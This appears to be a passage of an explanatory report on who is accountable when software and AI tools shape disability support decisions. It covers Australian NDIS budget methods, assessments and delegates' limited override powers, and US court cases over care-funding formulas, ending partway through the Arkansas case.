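# Human accountability for AI-assisted decisions about disability support: funding, staffing and care

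## Who decides what in disability support, and where AI tools come in

Disability support is practical help that lets a person with disability get through the day and take part in ordinary life, such as a worker who assists with showering and meals, a therapist, a wheelchair, or a house with staff on site overnight. Governments fund much of this help, and charities, companies and sole traders deliver it. Funders and providers now use software, some of it artificial intelligence (AI), to work out budgets, fill rosters and write care records. When one of these tools contributes to a bad decision, the person affected needs to find a human who had the power to decide otherwise and can put it right.

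### How the NDIS works

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) gives individual funding to people with permanent and significant disability. A person who qualifies becomes a participant and receives a plan that sets a budget and the kinds of support it can pay for. The National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA) decides who qualifies, approves plans and pays claims. The law gives most of these decisions to the agency's chief executive, and officials called delegates make them on the chief executive's behalf.

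According to the NDIA's *Quarterly Report Q4 2025–26* (2026), 782,013 people had approved plans on 30 June 2026, and the scheme cost $51.2 billion over the preceding year, 10.5% more than the year before. One in ten Australian children aged five to seven is a participant. Among adults, the biggest groups are people with autism, intellectual disability and psychosocial disability (disability arising from a mental health condition).

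Participants spend their budgets with providers, the organisations and sole traders who deliver support. A participant can ask NDIA to pay the bills directly but, under NDIA's definition of this arrangement, can then use only registered providers. Others handle the money themselves or use a plan manager, a business that claims the money and pays the invoices. Plan managers have no say over the size of the budget.

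A separate regulator, the NDIS Quality and Safeguards Commission (NDIS Commission), registers providers, takes complaints about them and oversees behaviour support. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) judged the Commission only "partly effective" and found that it lacked full information about the market it regulates. In the last quarter of 2024–25, 16,363 registered and 254,018 unregistered providers were active.

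This division of labour matters to someone who has just lost six hours of help a week. The NDIA may have cut the budget, the provider may have failed to find a worker, or the plan manager may have left an invoice unpaid. Each has its own complaints process, and the participant has to work out which one to use.

The Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), a briefing for members of parliament, identified slower growth in spending and participant numbers as the main aim of that year's reforms. The minister's early modelling put participant numbers at about 600,000 by the end of the decade, against a forecast of well over 900,000. Parliament had passed the new laws by late August 2026, according to the NDIA's *Securing the NDIS for future generations* (2026), and they expressly permit computer programs to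 make some decisions. Participants can therefore reasonably ask whether a new budgeting tool is meant to measure need, contain cost, or do both.

### Funding, staffing and daily care

Funding decisions determine whether a person enters the scheme and how much support their plan will cover. A delegate makes these decisions, but software has contributed to them for years. iTnews' *Automated NDIS assessments to stay but with "human element"* described a program that generated a "typical support package" from the participant's age, disability and level of function, and from the average needs of people in the same categories. Staff could change the package if it did not fit.

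The Guardian's *Government Using Machine Learning to Aid in NDIS Planning, Documents Reveal* (2025) later revealed a briefing in which NDIA officials confirmed using machine learning for these draft budgets in first plans. They wrote that the algorithm only made recommendations and that delegates made the decisions. An NDIA spokesperson also told the newspaper that the agency did not use AI "for any decisions on NDIS funding or eligibility". Both statements can be true only if a recommended budget is not part of the decision, which seems doubtful because the delegate starts with the program's figure.

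A new planning process is due to start in April 2027. A trained assessor will hold a guided conversation with the participant, called a support needs assessment, and a budget method will turn the results into a funding amount. Officials at the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) wrote in a ministerial briefing that the assessment "is not an automated process". The Guardian had earlier reported, from an internal NDIA staff briefing, that a program would generate the plans and that staff would have no discretion to amend them. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the department was describing the conversation and the newspaper was describing the resulting plan.

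Staffing decisions belong mostly to providers. A manager chooses whom to hire, and a coordinator chooses which worker goes to which participant and when. Workers feel the result in their hours and pay. Participants feel it in who turns up to wash them, or in whether anyone does. The tools include programs that rank job applicants, rostering software that matches shifts to qualifications and travel distance, and online platforms through which participants find workers for themselves. (Platform providers have had to register since 1 July 2026.)

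Providers have a strong financial motive to buy such software. The consultancy KordaMentha analysed 26 large providers for *Australia's Disability Provider Outlook 2026* (2026) and found that 16 ran an operating deficit in the 2025 financial year. Wages are their main cost, so small changes in rostering, overtime or travel time have a large effect on their finances. But a roster that minimises travel may send a stranger to someone who needs a worker they know.

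Daily care decisions are smaller and far more frequent. A support worker decides whether a cough needs a doctor, how to respond when a participant refuses lunch, and what to write down at the end of the shift. Supervisors and behaviour support practitioners decide what goes into the written plans that workers follow. AI is used mainly for the paperwork, where software turns dictation into notes, summarises a month of records or drafts a plan for a practitioner to edit. An error in a note can affect later decisions. If a draft wrongly records that a man showered without help, and the worker signs it, the note may later be used as evidence that he needs less funding.

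The regulator, the NDIS Commission, also uses AI. According to its *Artificial intelligence (AI) transparency statement* (2026), staff planned to have large language models label complaints and incident reports, for instance by marking those in which a participant was physically injured. The models do not make or recommend regulatory decisions. The statement covers the Commission's own tools, not those that providers buy.

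NDIA, which sets the budgets, does not have to publish an AI transparency statement, although the body that regulates providers does. NDIA is a corporate Commonwealth entity, and the federal policy that requires these statements does not apply to such entities, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI transparency statements* page. Information Age's *Government agencies fail AI transparency test* reported in 2025 that NDIA had not published one voluntarily. A month earlier, the agency had invited bids for technology to "accurately predict support needs" and told bidders that they could propose AI.

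### Rules, models and generated text

A fixed-rule program follows instructions that people wrote in advance. Suppose a rule adds seven hours of support a week (an invented number) for anyone who needs help getting out of bed. The program adds seven hours every time, and anyone who has the rule and the facts can redo the calculation. The result can be wrong because the rule is bad, the facts are wrong, or the question doesn't fit the person's life. For example, a woman who gets up unaided on most mornings, but not after a seizure, can't accurately answer yes or no when asked whether she needs help getting out of bed.

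To build a statistical model, developers supply records of past participants, and software finds the combination of age, diagnosis and function scores that best predicts what those people received. Building a model this way is called machine learning. The model then produces an estimate for a new participant based on people with similar records.

In *AI in the NDIS*, Barrett quotes a speaker at a sector summit who feared that recommended plans would "average towards the mean". The fear is statistically sound, because when a model lacks data on what makes a person's needs unusually high, it will tend to underestimate those needs, even if its errors cancel out across the whole scheme. A second problem is that records of past budgets show what the NDIA approved, which may not be what people needed.

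Generative AI produces new content, such as a summary or a care note, in response to a request. Large language models are generative AI systems that write text. Their typical fault is writing fluent sentences that are untrue, and they may describe the same event differently if asked twice.

How much power a tool has is separate from how it works. A decision-support tool produces a recommendation that a person with authority reviews and can replace, which is called an override. A program decides when its output takes effect without that review. Some arrangements fall in between. *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026), a submission from the Human Technology Institute in Sydney, describes the tool that Australia uses to set home-care funding for older people. A human assessor conducts the assessment but must accept the result the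 system generates, so the tool in effect decides the result.

That example doesn't depend on AI, and a plain formula can leave people just as stuck. Brennan and colleagues also point to the automated system that suspends and cancels payments to jobseekers. In 2025, the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that cancellations under it were unlawful. The program followed its instructions but, as the title of the Ombudsman's report indicates, nobody had updated them after the law changed.

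Brennan and colleagues distinguish decisions that require discretion from those that do not. If a benefit goes to everyone listed in a certain database, nothing is lost when a machine does the checking. But if the law requires a judgement about a person's circumstances, a formula replaces it with an earlier judgement about people in general, made by whoever chose the weights. The delegate who signs the plan may be unable to say why the answer is seven hours rather than ten. To the participant, the formula is hard to tell apart from a machine-learning model that nobody can interpret.

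One advantage of a formula is that an agency can publish its rules and weights, so that people can check them line by line. In December 2025 twelve Disability Representative Organisations, national bodies that the government funds to speak for people with disability, objected that computer-generated decisions "cannot explain how they reached a conclusion". This is true of secret formulas and many learned models, but not of a formula published in full. The organisations' immediate request was for NDIA to disclose where it will use automation, what data the automation relies on and how much human oversight there will be.

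### What it means to be accountable

Being accountable for a decision can mean having authority over it, having to explain it, or bearing the consequences if it is wrong. In an office with paper files, one official might have had both the authority and the duty to explain, and borne some of the consequences. Software makes it easy for these to be split among different people.

For example, a participant's new budget might no longer cover overnight help. The delegate has the legal power to approve the plan. But if the delegate cannot change the program's figure, whoever designed the budget method controls the amount in practice, even though the delegate signs the plan.

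Explaining a decision is a separate job that needs different knowledge. NDIA's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Generative AI, and Machine Learning* (2024), an interim policy, required staff to be able to "explain, justify and take ownership" of any advice or decision they made using AI. This is a good, demanding standard, but the agency wrote the policy for a trial of Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant. The glossary's example of machine learning is about buying software licences and doesn't mention draft participant budgets, for which NDIA was already using the technique. A delegate can report the figure the tool produced, but probably only the people who built the tool know why it produced that figure.

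The participant is the first to bear the consequences of a wrong decision, for example by lying in one position all night because nobody is there to turn her. An official may face discipline, a provider may lose its registration or a court case, and a software supplier may face no consequences, depending on its contract. The person with the most to lose usually had the least authority over the decision, and changing job titles does not alter that. An agency or provider can, however, make sure that whoever holds the authority can explain the decision and has something at stake if it is wrong.

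### Why errors do more harm here

If a wrong decision about disability support takes a month to correct, it can do harm that back payment does not repair, whereas a tax refund can often wait that long. Stevie Lang Howson, a participant and advocate, told The Guardian that NDIS plans determine how often a person can get to the bathroom or leave the house, and whether a wheelchair is so small that it causes pain. Brennan and colleagues argue more broadly that automated systems tend to do most harm to people who rely on government to meet basic needs.

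Participants may be unable to switch providers. The NDIA calls places where few supports are available "thin markets", and it is trying other ways of commissioning services in Wadeye, in the Northern Territory. In Carnarvon, in Western Australia, participants' use of their plan budgets rose from 48% to 57% during 2025–26, which the NDIA counts as progress, though 43% still went unspent. Where a town has only one provider, a participant who dislikes its rostering system can only accept the roster or go without support. The ANAO found that the NDIS Commission had no arrangements to monitor and reduce the risk of providers withdrawing unexpectedly, although this is one of its core functions.

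Many participants also find it harder to notice an error and report it. A person who does not use speech, or who has an intellectual disability, may be unable to read a budget letter or tell an assessor that a score is wrong. The Disability Representative Organisations thought the difficulty was greatest for people without family, an advocate or a lawyer to help. If a tool's mistakes are caught only when people object, these participants are the least protected.

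Others know that something is wrong but keep quiet. A complaint about a support worker may reach the manager who writes next week's roster, and a complaint about a budget goes to the agency that will set the next one. Fear of retaliation is reasonable even if nobody retaliates, because the person still needs the service while the complaint is handled. Complaint figures are therefore hard to interpret, since they don't count people who decided against complaining. The NDIA received 10,867 complaints from participants in the June 2026 quarter, or about 14 for every 1,000 participants, the lowest rate in two years. Faster service probably explains part of the fall. The ANAO reported that only 24% of respondents to the NDIS Commission's 2024 survey trusted the Commission "a lot" or "completely" to help with problems in NDIS services.

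### Supported decision-making and the UN Convention

Supported decision-making means giving a person the help they need to make their own decision. A supporter might explain a draft plan in pictures, arrange three short meetings instead of one long one, or interpret gestures that a stranger would miss. In substitute decision-making, a guardian or other appointee decides for the person, often according to what the appointee thinks is best.

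The idea's legal basis is the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, a United Nations treaty of 2006 that Australia ratified in 2008. Article 12 recognises that people with disability have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and it obliges governments to provide the support people may need to exercise that capacity. Safeguards must respect the person's will and preferences and protect against conflicts of interest and undue influence. The UN committee that monitors the treaty reads Article 12 as requiring an end to substitute decision-making. Australia, however, declared on ratification that it understands the Convention to allow substitute decision-making as a last resort, with safeguards.

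Several other duties are relevant to the decisions described above. Governments must make information and communications technology accessible (Article 9) and protect people from exploitation, violence and abuse (Article 16). Article 19 covers the right to live in the community, with access to the personal assistance this requires, and Article 27 covers work. Article 4 requires governments to consult people with disability closely, through their representative organisations, on laws and policies that concern them.

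Australian courts do not enforce treaties directly, but one of the NDIS Act's stated objects is to give effect to this one. The Parliamentary Library quoted a warning from Parliament's human rights committee that the 2026 Bill would probably restrict access to the scheme and could reduce participants' independence.

The Convention predates today's AI tools and contains no rule about them, but its requirements apply to a budget whether a person or an AI tool calculated it. If a participant is given a final budget with no explanation, she cannot exercise her will or preference about it, and a supporter cannot help her weigh it. The NDIA had tried out its new assessment with 300 participants by mid-2026 and aims to reach up to 10,000 by early 2027. Early testers told the NDIA that the conversation was respectful and asked for clearer information about how the agency makes its decisions.

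## How an assessment becomes a support budget

All current NDIS plans are old framework plans. For these plans, a delegate decides which supports are reasonable and necessary for the participant, and the budget is the total cost of those supports. Under new framework planning, the NDIA will first assess the whole person and then calculate a total budget, most of which the participant can spend flexibly. The delegate will have much less say over the amount.

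### Tools behind existing plans

Delegates who write old framework plans can start from a software-generated draft, such as the typical support package, which is based on averages for similar people. A second program, the plan conversation support tool, helps staff draft a plan and work out its cost. Lyons (2025) reported in *NDIS plans will be computer-generated, with human involvement dramatically cut* that staff can amend drafts from both tools before finalising a plan. She did not list the data that go into the second tool, though its name suggests they come from the planning conversation.

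Delegates have the same formal power over the machine-learned drafts used in first plans, though a learned model's figure is harder to check than an average. The NDIA has not always acknowledged that these tools exist. According to iTnews, the agency received a freedom of information request about when it had begun using algorithms to assess plan funding. It found no documents and explained that it did "not use algorithms to assess plan funding". iTnews suggested that the NDIA might be distinguishing between tools that guide a funding decision and tools that make it. That distinction matters only if delegates actually change the drafts, and none of these accounts includes figures on how often they do.

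An earlier government tried to give software a larger role. It hired allied health professionals to assess participants, and a tool then matched each person to one of 400 "personas" and assigned a budget based on that persona. The government never published the tool's code. Disability groups objected that 400 types could not cover the range of participants' needs, and the government dropped the plan in July 2021.

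Existing budgets are also changing before the new process starts. The NDIS's *Changes to support budgets from 1 October* (2026) announced that some would fall over the following 12 months. A participant who loses funding in mid-2027 will therefore have to find out whether the cut came from that measure, a delegate's decision or the new calculation.

### The support needs assessment

Adults will start moving to new framework plans in April 2027, and the government expects every participant to have moved by December 2030. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's August 2026 consultation paper, *New Framework Planning Rules*, divides the assessment into four parts.

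The core part of the assessment is a modified version of the Instrument for the Classification and Assessment of Support Needs, or I-CAN. The University of Melbourne and the Centre for Disability Studies developed this structured interview, and Australian disability services have used it for 20 years. It covers 12 areas of life, divided into 54 topics. Under self-care, for example, the assessor asks about eating and drinking, personal care, toileting and dressing. For each topic, the assessor records how much support the participant needs and how often.

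A second questionnaire covers the participant's circumstances, including living arrangements, work, equipment and help from family. It is meant to record the difference between two women with identical I-CAN ratings when, for example, one lives alone and the other lives with a sister who gets up at night to turn her.

Some participants will also need one or more of 23 targeted assessments, on subjects such as epilepsy, swallowing, home modifications and behaviour support. For most of these, the assessor must check whether the participant has relevant reports from health professionals.

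In the fourth part, rules translate this information into the types of NDIS support the participant needs. Nobody has to talk to the participant at this stage, and software could do the work. So even if a trained person conducts every interview, part of what the department calls the assessment is already a calculation.

The assessor then writes the needs assessment report required by section 32L of the NDIS Act. It records the types and frequency of support, the questionnaire answers and any targeted results. A delegate checks that the report is complete and follows the rules. People who responded to an earlier consultation had asked to see the report before the NDIA set the budget. The August paper says participants will receive a copy but does not say when.

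The 2026 amendments narrow the needs that an assessment can count. In its explanatory memorandum to the Bill, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing says a need must now arise "directly" from an impairment for which the person qualified for the scheme, and that it is not enough for the impairment to contribute to the need. For example, a man who qualified because of an intellectual disability might need help on stairs partly because of an old knee injury. Someone then has to decide which is the direct cause. The department adds that the process will still take account of a person's characteristics and surroundings, but this does not make it easier to determine the direct cause with a standard form.

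The amendments also change what evidence an assessor may use. Previously, the Act would have let assessors consider any information about the participant in the NDIA's files. Some people worried during consultation that those files contained irrelevant or incorrect records, so NDIS rules will instead list what assessors must consider and what they must ignore. Assessors must also consider any reports that the NDIA formally requested for the assessment. Rules that the government has yet to release will determine whether assessors must read a specialist's letter that a participant sends unasked. At the staff briefing that Lyons reported, a senior manager said assessors would not be required to consider independent medical evidence from participants.

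Assessors can be NDIA staff, consultants or other people named in the rules. The memorandum treats the power to name other people as having no "significant policy or financial implications". Participants may disagree, because their budget will be lower if an assessor misses a need. In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *NDIS Rules* (2026), a report on 1,518 consultation responses, respondents called for assessors with allied health or equivalent disability expertise. They feared others would miss clinical details, especially when a person's needs fluctuate. NDIA managers had told staff that an allied health background would be highly desirable but not mandatory.

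### From a needs report to an amount of money

The core assessment tool identifies needs without referring to NDIS supports. It might record that a man needs frequent physical help with dressing, but it doesn't convert this into hours of a support worker's time. Section 32K provides for a budget method to make that conversion. The size of the budget depends on the conversion as well as the assessment, so evidence that I-CAN measures need reliably doesn't show that the budget is large enough.

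Under the amendments, the method can identify which supports a participant needs, assign a level of need to each, and attach an amount of money to each level. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing has grouped NDIS supports into 18 categories. Its budget fact sheet, *New framework planning*, lists five ways of setting the amounts.

| Basis for the amount | How it works | Examples |
|---|---|---|
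| Estimated hours | Hours of assessed need multiplied by an hourly price | In-home support, nursing |
| Relative level of need | Assessment results place the participant in a level, which has a corresponding budget | Community support, therapy, support coordination |
| Quote or benchmark | An approved quote or a standard market price | Home modifications, larger equipment |
| Policy amount | An amount that officials set and reflect in the NDIS price schedule | Behaviour support, private transport |
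| Single amount | One amount for everyone who is eligible | Specialised driver training, plan management |

Eight categories form a flexible budget, which the participant can spend across all eight. The other ten are stated supports, and their funding must be spent on its stated purpose. Participants in remote places then get more funding in most categories. Funding for in-home support is reduced to account for help from family and friends, based on how often they help and how durable the arrangement is.

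This subtraction goes against what respondents had asked for. They wanted unpaid help to be treated as voluntary and limited, and not to determine how much funding a person receives. Some Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander respondents feared that the NDIA would interpret cultural obligations as unlimited capacity to provide care. The formula requires a figure for unpaid care, and that figure will be wrong if it includes help at night from a sister who is exhausted and about to stop.

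According to the department's memorandum, the method can also set a maximum for any support or group of supports, which no calculation may exceed. The department gives the example of a cap on home modifications. If an assessor correctly records that a woman needs a hoist, a wider bathroom and a ramp, but the approved quotes come to more than the cap, she gets only the capped amount.

The amount for a level of need may also be more than, equal to or less than the actual cost of the support, because no formula can match every invoice. A shortfall can have serious consequences. Suppose, with invented figures, that the method allows $1,950 a week for 30 hours of help, but the only available provider charges $78 an hour. The participant can then buy only 25 hours a week, five fewer than they need, even though the NDIA assessed the need and applied the method correctly.

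Two further amendments make the result harder to trace. The calculation may use information that is not in the needs report, so a copy of the report may not be enough to reproduce the budget. The rules can also adopt NDIA documents, such as price lists and the assessment manual, as updated from time to time. This saves the government from making a new rule whenever prices rise, but NDIA staff could also change people's budgets by revising a questionnaire or a benchmark price, without changing the rule's text.

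### What a delegate can change

The most detailed account of delegates' powers comes from an online briefing that NDIA managers gave to several hundred Queensland staff on 13 November 2025. One staff member asked whether the assessor would decide a participant's funding, and Desmond Lee, the general manager who ran the session, said no. A director then explained that delegates could not change the budget either. They could accept the assessment that had generated it or request a replacement. The director said that, unlike the typical support package, the new process "doesn't provide a recommendation" but an actual budget.

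Lee nevertheless told delegates that they would be the "quality assurer" and would need to be able to say that the participant had the right plan. A delegate who was sure that the interview was accurate but thought the budget was too small could only respond by asking for another interview.

The NDIA told Lyons that "it is not an automated system" and that trained and accredited assessors would conduct the assessments. This reply, like the department's later statement, describes the interview but leaves unclear whether a delegate can replace the resulting budget amount. The agency's assurance about AI doesn't resolve this, because an ordinary formula can set the budget without AI. Whether the Act lets a computer program make the decision by itself is a separate legal question.

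The documents the government has published since then mostly support the director's account. The budget fact sheet describes the method as rules that NDIA staff must follow. In the consultation paper, the department proposes a default amount for community support "rather than an amount determined through delegate discretion". A delegate will review the budget before approving the plan, but the paper mentions no power to change the figure. If a participant has concerns about the needs report, the delegate will discuss them and consider a replacement assessment.

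Delegates keep some decisions. In a fact sheet on building a plan, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) lists among them how long the plan will last and who will manage the money. Under the August paper, the delegate also decides whether a participant is eligible for a plan manager. For expensive equipment and home modifications, the rules may require the agency to be satisfied that a quote is value for money before it releases the funding. These decisions affect how a participant uses a budget or whether a particular purchase goes ahead, but none of them lets the delegate add a night's support because the calculated hours look too low.

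The rules are not final as of early October 2026. The consultation closes on 14 October, and the department plans to release draft rules later in the year. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Table of new framework planning rules* (2026) gives the purpose of the budget method rule as transparency about how the agency determined a participant's total funding. The department has published the categories and the general approach to each, but the detailed calculations still need further testing. The final rule could still include an exception that lets a delegate depart from the calculated result. Barrett has asked the NDIA to state plainly whether a delegate can increase a budget the model generates, but the published documents contain no direct answer.

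### How a two-point error can cost 416 hours

An invented example shows why the power to change the figure matters. Suppose the budget method gives 30 hours of support a week to anyone who scores 40 or more on an assessment, and 22 hours to anyone who scores less. A woman should score 41, but someone records 39. She loses 8 hours a week, or 416 hours a year. New framework plans can last up to five years, so she could lose 2,080 hours if nobody corrects the error.

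The threshold is what makes the error so damaging. If each point were worth half an hour a week, the same error would make her lose one hour a week, or 52 hours a year. Thresholds can also hide errors, because a man whose score should be 55 loses nothing if someone records 53. The actual method will probably contain both patterns. In-home support is to be based on an estimate of the hours needed, so an error there may change the budget roughly in proportion. Therapy and support coordination will depend on levels of need, so a single answer can affect the budget much more for a participant near a boundary.

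The interview could produce a wrong score. Respondents to the government's consultation worried that an assessor might meet them on a "good day", and some pointed out that people may mask the effects of their disability. A participant who has spent years learning to appear capable may tell a stranger that she manages her own medication, even though her brother phones every evening to remind her. The assessor will read the information back to her at the end, but she may well confirm the mistake. Respondents suggested spreading the interview over several sessions and accepting diaries or videos, which could show the assessor what a typical bad day looks like.

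The assessment may also leave out evidence, such as an occupational therapist's report on how often the woman falls, because the report arrives afterwards or the rules exclude that kind of document. Or the assessor may understand her correctly but select "weekly" instead of "daily" by mistake.

The agency's records can also contain a coding mistake made before the interview. The Justice and Equity Centre's *Submission on new framework planning NDIS Rules* (2026) criticised the NDIA for using medical diagnoses recorded on its system to determine funding while sending participants notices that list only broad categories of impairment. A participant can't correct a wrong diagnosis if the notice doesn't show it. The submission concerns current practice, and the role of recorded diagnoses in the new calculation is unclear.

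Even if every answer is recorded correctly, the budget can be too low. Whoever designs the scoring chooses weights, which set how much each answer adds to the total. If they give too little weight to overnight help, the woman might score 39 without any recording error. The threshold is also a choice, and setting it at 38 would have given her the 30 hours. Finally, if the price table lags behind wages, the budget can be too small to pay for the correct number of hours.

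A replacement assessment can fix a poor interview, a missing report or a wrong entry, but it will repeat any fault in the weights, threshold or prices because the NDIA will apply the same method to the new answers. The director at the briefing said the delegate's task was to check that the assessor had completed the assessment correctly and that the inputs were right. If a badly placed threshold makes a budget too low, a delegate who does this job well will still approve it. Only the people who control the rules and price lists can correct the threshold, and they do not deal with individual plans.

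Errors that give people too much support are less likely to be discovered. If someone records 41 for a woman whose correct score is 39, she receives 416 extra hours a year and has little reason to complain. The NDIA can't judge the accuracy of its method from requests for replacement assessments, because most will come from people who think they received too little.

### Treating people alike and fitting the person

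One argument for a formula is that it produces the same budget from the same facts. The independent review of the NDIS found current planning inconsistent and inequitable, and many opponents of automation have made the same complaint. If two people with the same needs get 30 and 22 hours of support because different delegates handled their plans, neither can learn much from the other's result. Delegates may also be swayed by a family that argues well, or give too little weight to a woman's account of her pain. The NDIA also expects the new process to spare participants the time and expense of collecting medical evidence.

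Appeals suggest that delegates' discretion has not protected participants especially well. Lyons reported 7,132 new tribunal cases against NDIA decisions in the year to June 2025, and the decision changed in 73% of them. People who appeal are not typical of all participants, so this figure can't show how often ordinary plans are wrong. It also can't separate delegates' mistakes from the software's. Still, it is reason to doubt that keeping the present arrangement would be safe.

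A formula produces the same budget from the same answers, but two assessors may enter different answers for the same person. If one assessor scores the woman in the example at 41 and another scores her at 39, both budgets follow the method exactly, but the amount of help she gets depends on who assessed her. Some of the planner's judgement and bias will move to the assessor. To find out how much, the NDIA could have two assessors rate the same participants independently and publish how often the budgets differ.

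The assessment must also work for different kinds of disability. The department describes its method as independently validated, but Amaze (2026), an autism organisation, objected in March that nobody had yet tested the proposed tool for validity, accessibility or cultural safety with autistic people. Both claims may be true, because a tool can perform well in one group and badly in another. Autistic people are among the largest groups of participants, so it would be a serious omission if the tool has still not been tested with them.

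The opposing worry is that budgets will drift towards an average. How far this happens under the new method will depend on the category. An estimate of in-home hours can follow one person's needs quite closely, whereas levels and default amounts give the same sum to people with different needs. Suppose a level provides 30 hours of help a week and includes one person who needs 24 and another who needs 36. The level matches their average need, but the second person goes without six hours of help a week.

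Flexible funding helps when an assessment divides a budget badly. If a man's therapy amount is too high and his community support amount too low, he can move money between them without asking a delegate. This is an advantage over plans that fund individual items, but it does little for someone whose needs the assessment underestimates in every category, because that person has no surplus to move.

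The source of the amounts also matters because past budgets are an imperfect record of need. Barrett gives the example of First Nations communities where demand looked small because few services existed. The Disability Representative Organisations similarly pointed out that historical data under-represents some people, including those with psychosocial disability or complex communication needs. It is uncertain how far this applies to the new budget method, because the government has not published how it derives the amounts. Respondents asked it to publish the weightings and show how scores become budgets.

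van Toorn (2025), in *Did we learn nothing from robodebt?*, opposes the removal of discretion but accepts that a more automated process may work for people whose disabilities fit standard categories. She expects the harm to fall on people whose needs are complex or fluctuate, and on those whose disability is compounded by poverty or discrimination that the assessment does not record. This is a prediction, since nobody yet has a new framework plan, but the mechanism is plausible. The further a person is from the cases that the designers had in mind, the more likely it is that something important has no place on the form.

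Letting delegates depart from the calculated amount, with written reasons, would help these participants most. It would also bring back some inconsistency, because delegates would use this power differently. The NDIA could limit this by publishing how often delegates use the power, for whom, and whether they raise or lower the amount. Frequent increases for people with epilepsy, for instance, would suggest that the method underestimates their needs and that its designers should change it.

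The NDIA is running mock assessments to learn whether the budgets match participants' needs. The average result won't be enough to show this. The agency would also need to report how many people's budgets were too small and by how many hours of support, with separate results for groups such as autistic adults, people with psychosocial disability and people in remote communities.

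## Court cases and inquiries over automated cuts to support

Idaho's health department set disability budgets by formula for years without counting how many people received too little. This omission came to light only because participants sued when their budgets fell. People in Arkansas and England have also gone to court over formulas for care funding. In Australia, a royal commission investigated automated welfare debts, and a funding tool for aged care has prompted an Ombudsman's investigation. In daily use, all these systems followed fixed rules, as the planned NDIS budget method will, so their faults are a fair guide to what could go wrong with it.

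### Idaho: a formula built on faulty records

Medicaid is the US public health insurance program for people on low incomes. States run it with federal money, and Idaho uses it to pay for support at home for adults with developmental disabilities who would otherwise qualify for care in an institution. About 3,600 people were in Idaho's program when they challenged its budget formula in *K.W. v. Armstrong*.

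The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) explains the calculation. An assessor met the participant and a relative or guardian, read any medical records and ticked boxes on a six-page form. For toileting, the assessor chose among four levels, from "independent" to "total support". The software started with a base amount and added or subtracted money for each answer. One woman's base amount was $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for where she lived, giving $30,167.94 before further adjustments. She then had to write a support plan that cost no more than the final figure.

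In July 2011 the department sent notices of lower budgets. The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho's *Class Action Complaint* alleged that some budgets had fallen by as much as 42% and that the department treated its method as a secret.

When the participants' lawyers finally saw how the department had built the tool, they found that its data were poor. The department had started with 3,512 participant records and discarded about 1,300 that were plainly wrong. Hundreds more had Medicaid numbers that matched nobody in its systems, and one listed a budget of $24 million. The software could use only 733 of the original records, about a fifth.

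The department replied that 733 records were enough for a statistically sound result. That would be a good answer if the missing records resembled the rest, but the region around the city of Caldwell had far fewer usable records than expected for its size. Judge B. Lynn Winmill also reasoned that so many known errors suggested there were others nobody had found.

One official estimated that the tool gave inadequate budgets to up to 10% of the program's 3,600 participants, or 360 people, and another thought that about 15%, or 540 people, might need more. The department pointed out that the average participant spent less than the authorised amount. Winmill was not persuaded, because that could be true even if hundreds of people had too little. The department knew that it should recalculate the tool every year but had not done so.

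Staff could once correct the tool's results through a process called reconsideration, and they raised 62% of the budgets they reviewed. Participants probably sought reconsideration when they had reason to think their budget was too low, so 62% is not an error rate for the whole program. Even so, such a high proportion should have prompted the department to examine the formula, but it abolished reconsideration instead.

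The appeals that remained were much weaker. Two program managers could raise a budget, but only if they decided that the participant's "health and safety" required it. In an appeal about a support plan, a hearing officer could uphold the decision or send it back, but could not increase the budget or approve a service that the department had rejected.

Early in the case, Winmill stopped the cuts and restored the budgets that people had before July 2011. He then twice refused to approve the department's proposed new notices, because participants still could not tell from them why their budgets had fallen. In 2015 the federal appeals court upheld his decision to extend this protection to everyone in or applying to the program, according to Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015). The department had argued that calculating a lower budget did not give anyone a right to a hearing.

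In his 2016 decision, Winmill went further and found a breach of due process, the constitutional requirement that a government give fair notice and a fair hearing before it takes away something a person is entitled to. The ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans* quotes his finding that the department "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights" and reports that he ordered substantial new safeguards.

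The two sides also negotiated. According to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*, the department agreed to write down what a participant must show to get a higher budget on health and safety grounds. It also agreed to explain budget changes better and to let participants copy their assessment records, including the book in which the assessor entered the scores. These terms gave people the means to check and dispute a calculation. The litigation continued, and in September 2017 the US District Court for the District of Idaho refused the department's request to dismiss the case (*Memorandum Decision and Order*, 2017).

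Idaho then considered another assessment tool, the SIS, whose publisher did not allow Medicaid recipients to read the manual. The state asked the court for permission to keep the manual from them. Magistrate Judge Candy Dale refused, and wrote that denying them access even during an appeal "defies logic". The ACLU of Idaho said the state would have to allow access to the manual or choose a different tool. Before signing a contract for an assessment tool, an agency should settle whether the people being assessed can read the manual, because a supplier's secrecy does not reduce the agency's duty to explain its decisions.

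### Arkansas: an algorithm in place of a nurse's judgement

In Arkansas, until the end of 2015, a nurse visited each person and used professional judgement to decide how many hours of home care they needed. On 1 January 2016, the state's Department of Human Services (DHS) began setting the hours with an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs). According to *Court Ordered Information*, a page that a judge made DHS publish, the department switched because the federal agency that oversees Medicaid had approved the state's new home-care program, ARChoices, on the understanding that DHS would allocate hours with an objective tool.

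Assessors still visited and asked many questions. About 60 of the answers went through a flowchart that placed the person in a group, and each group had a set number of hours of care. For some people, a score of three instead of four on one item meant dozens fewer hours a month. The algorithm determined how the groups compared, but state officials chose the number of hours for each. A person could therefore lose help because of a wrong score, a fault in the flowchart, or a political decision about how much care to fund.

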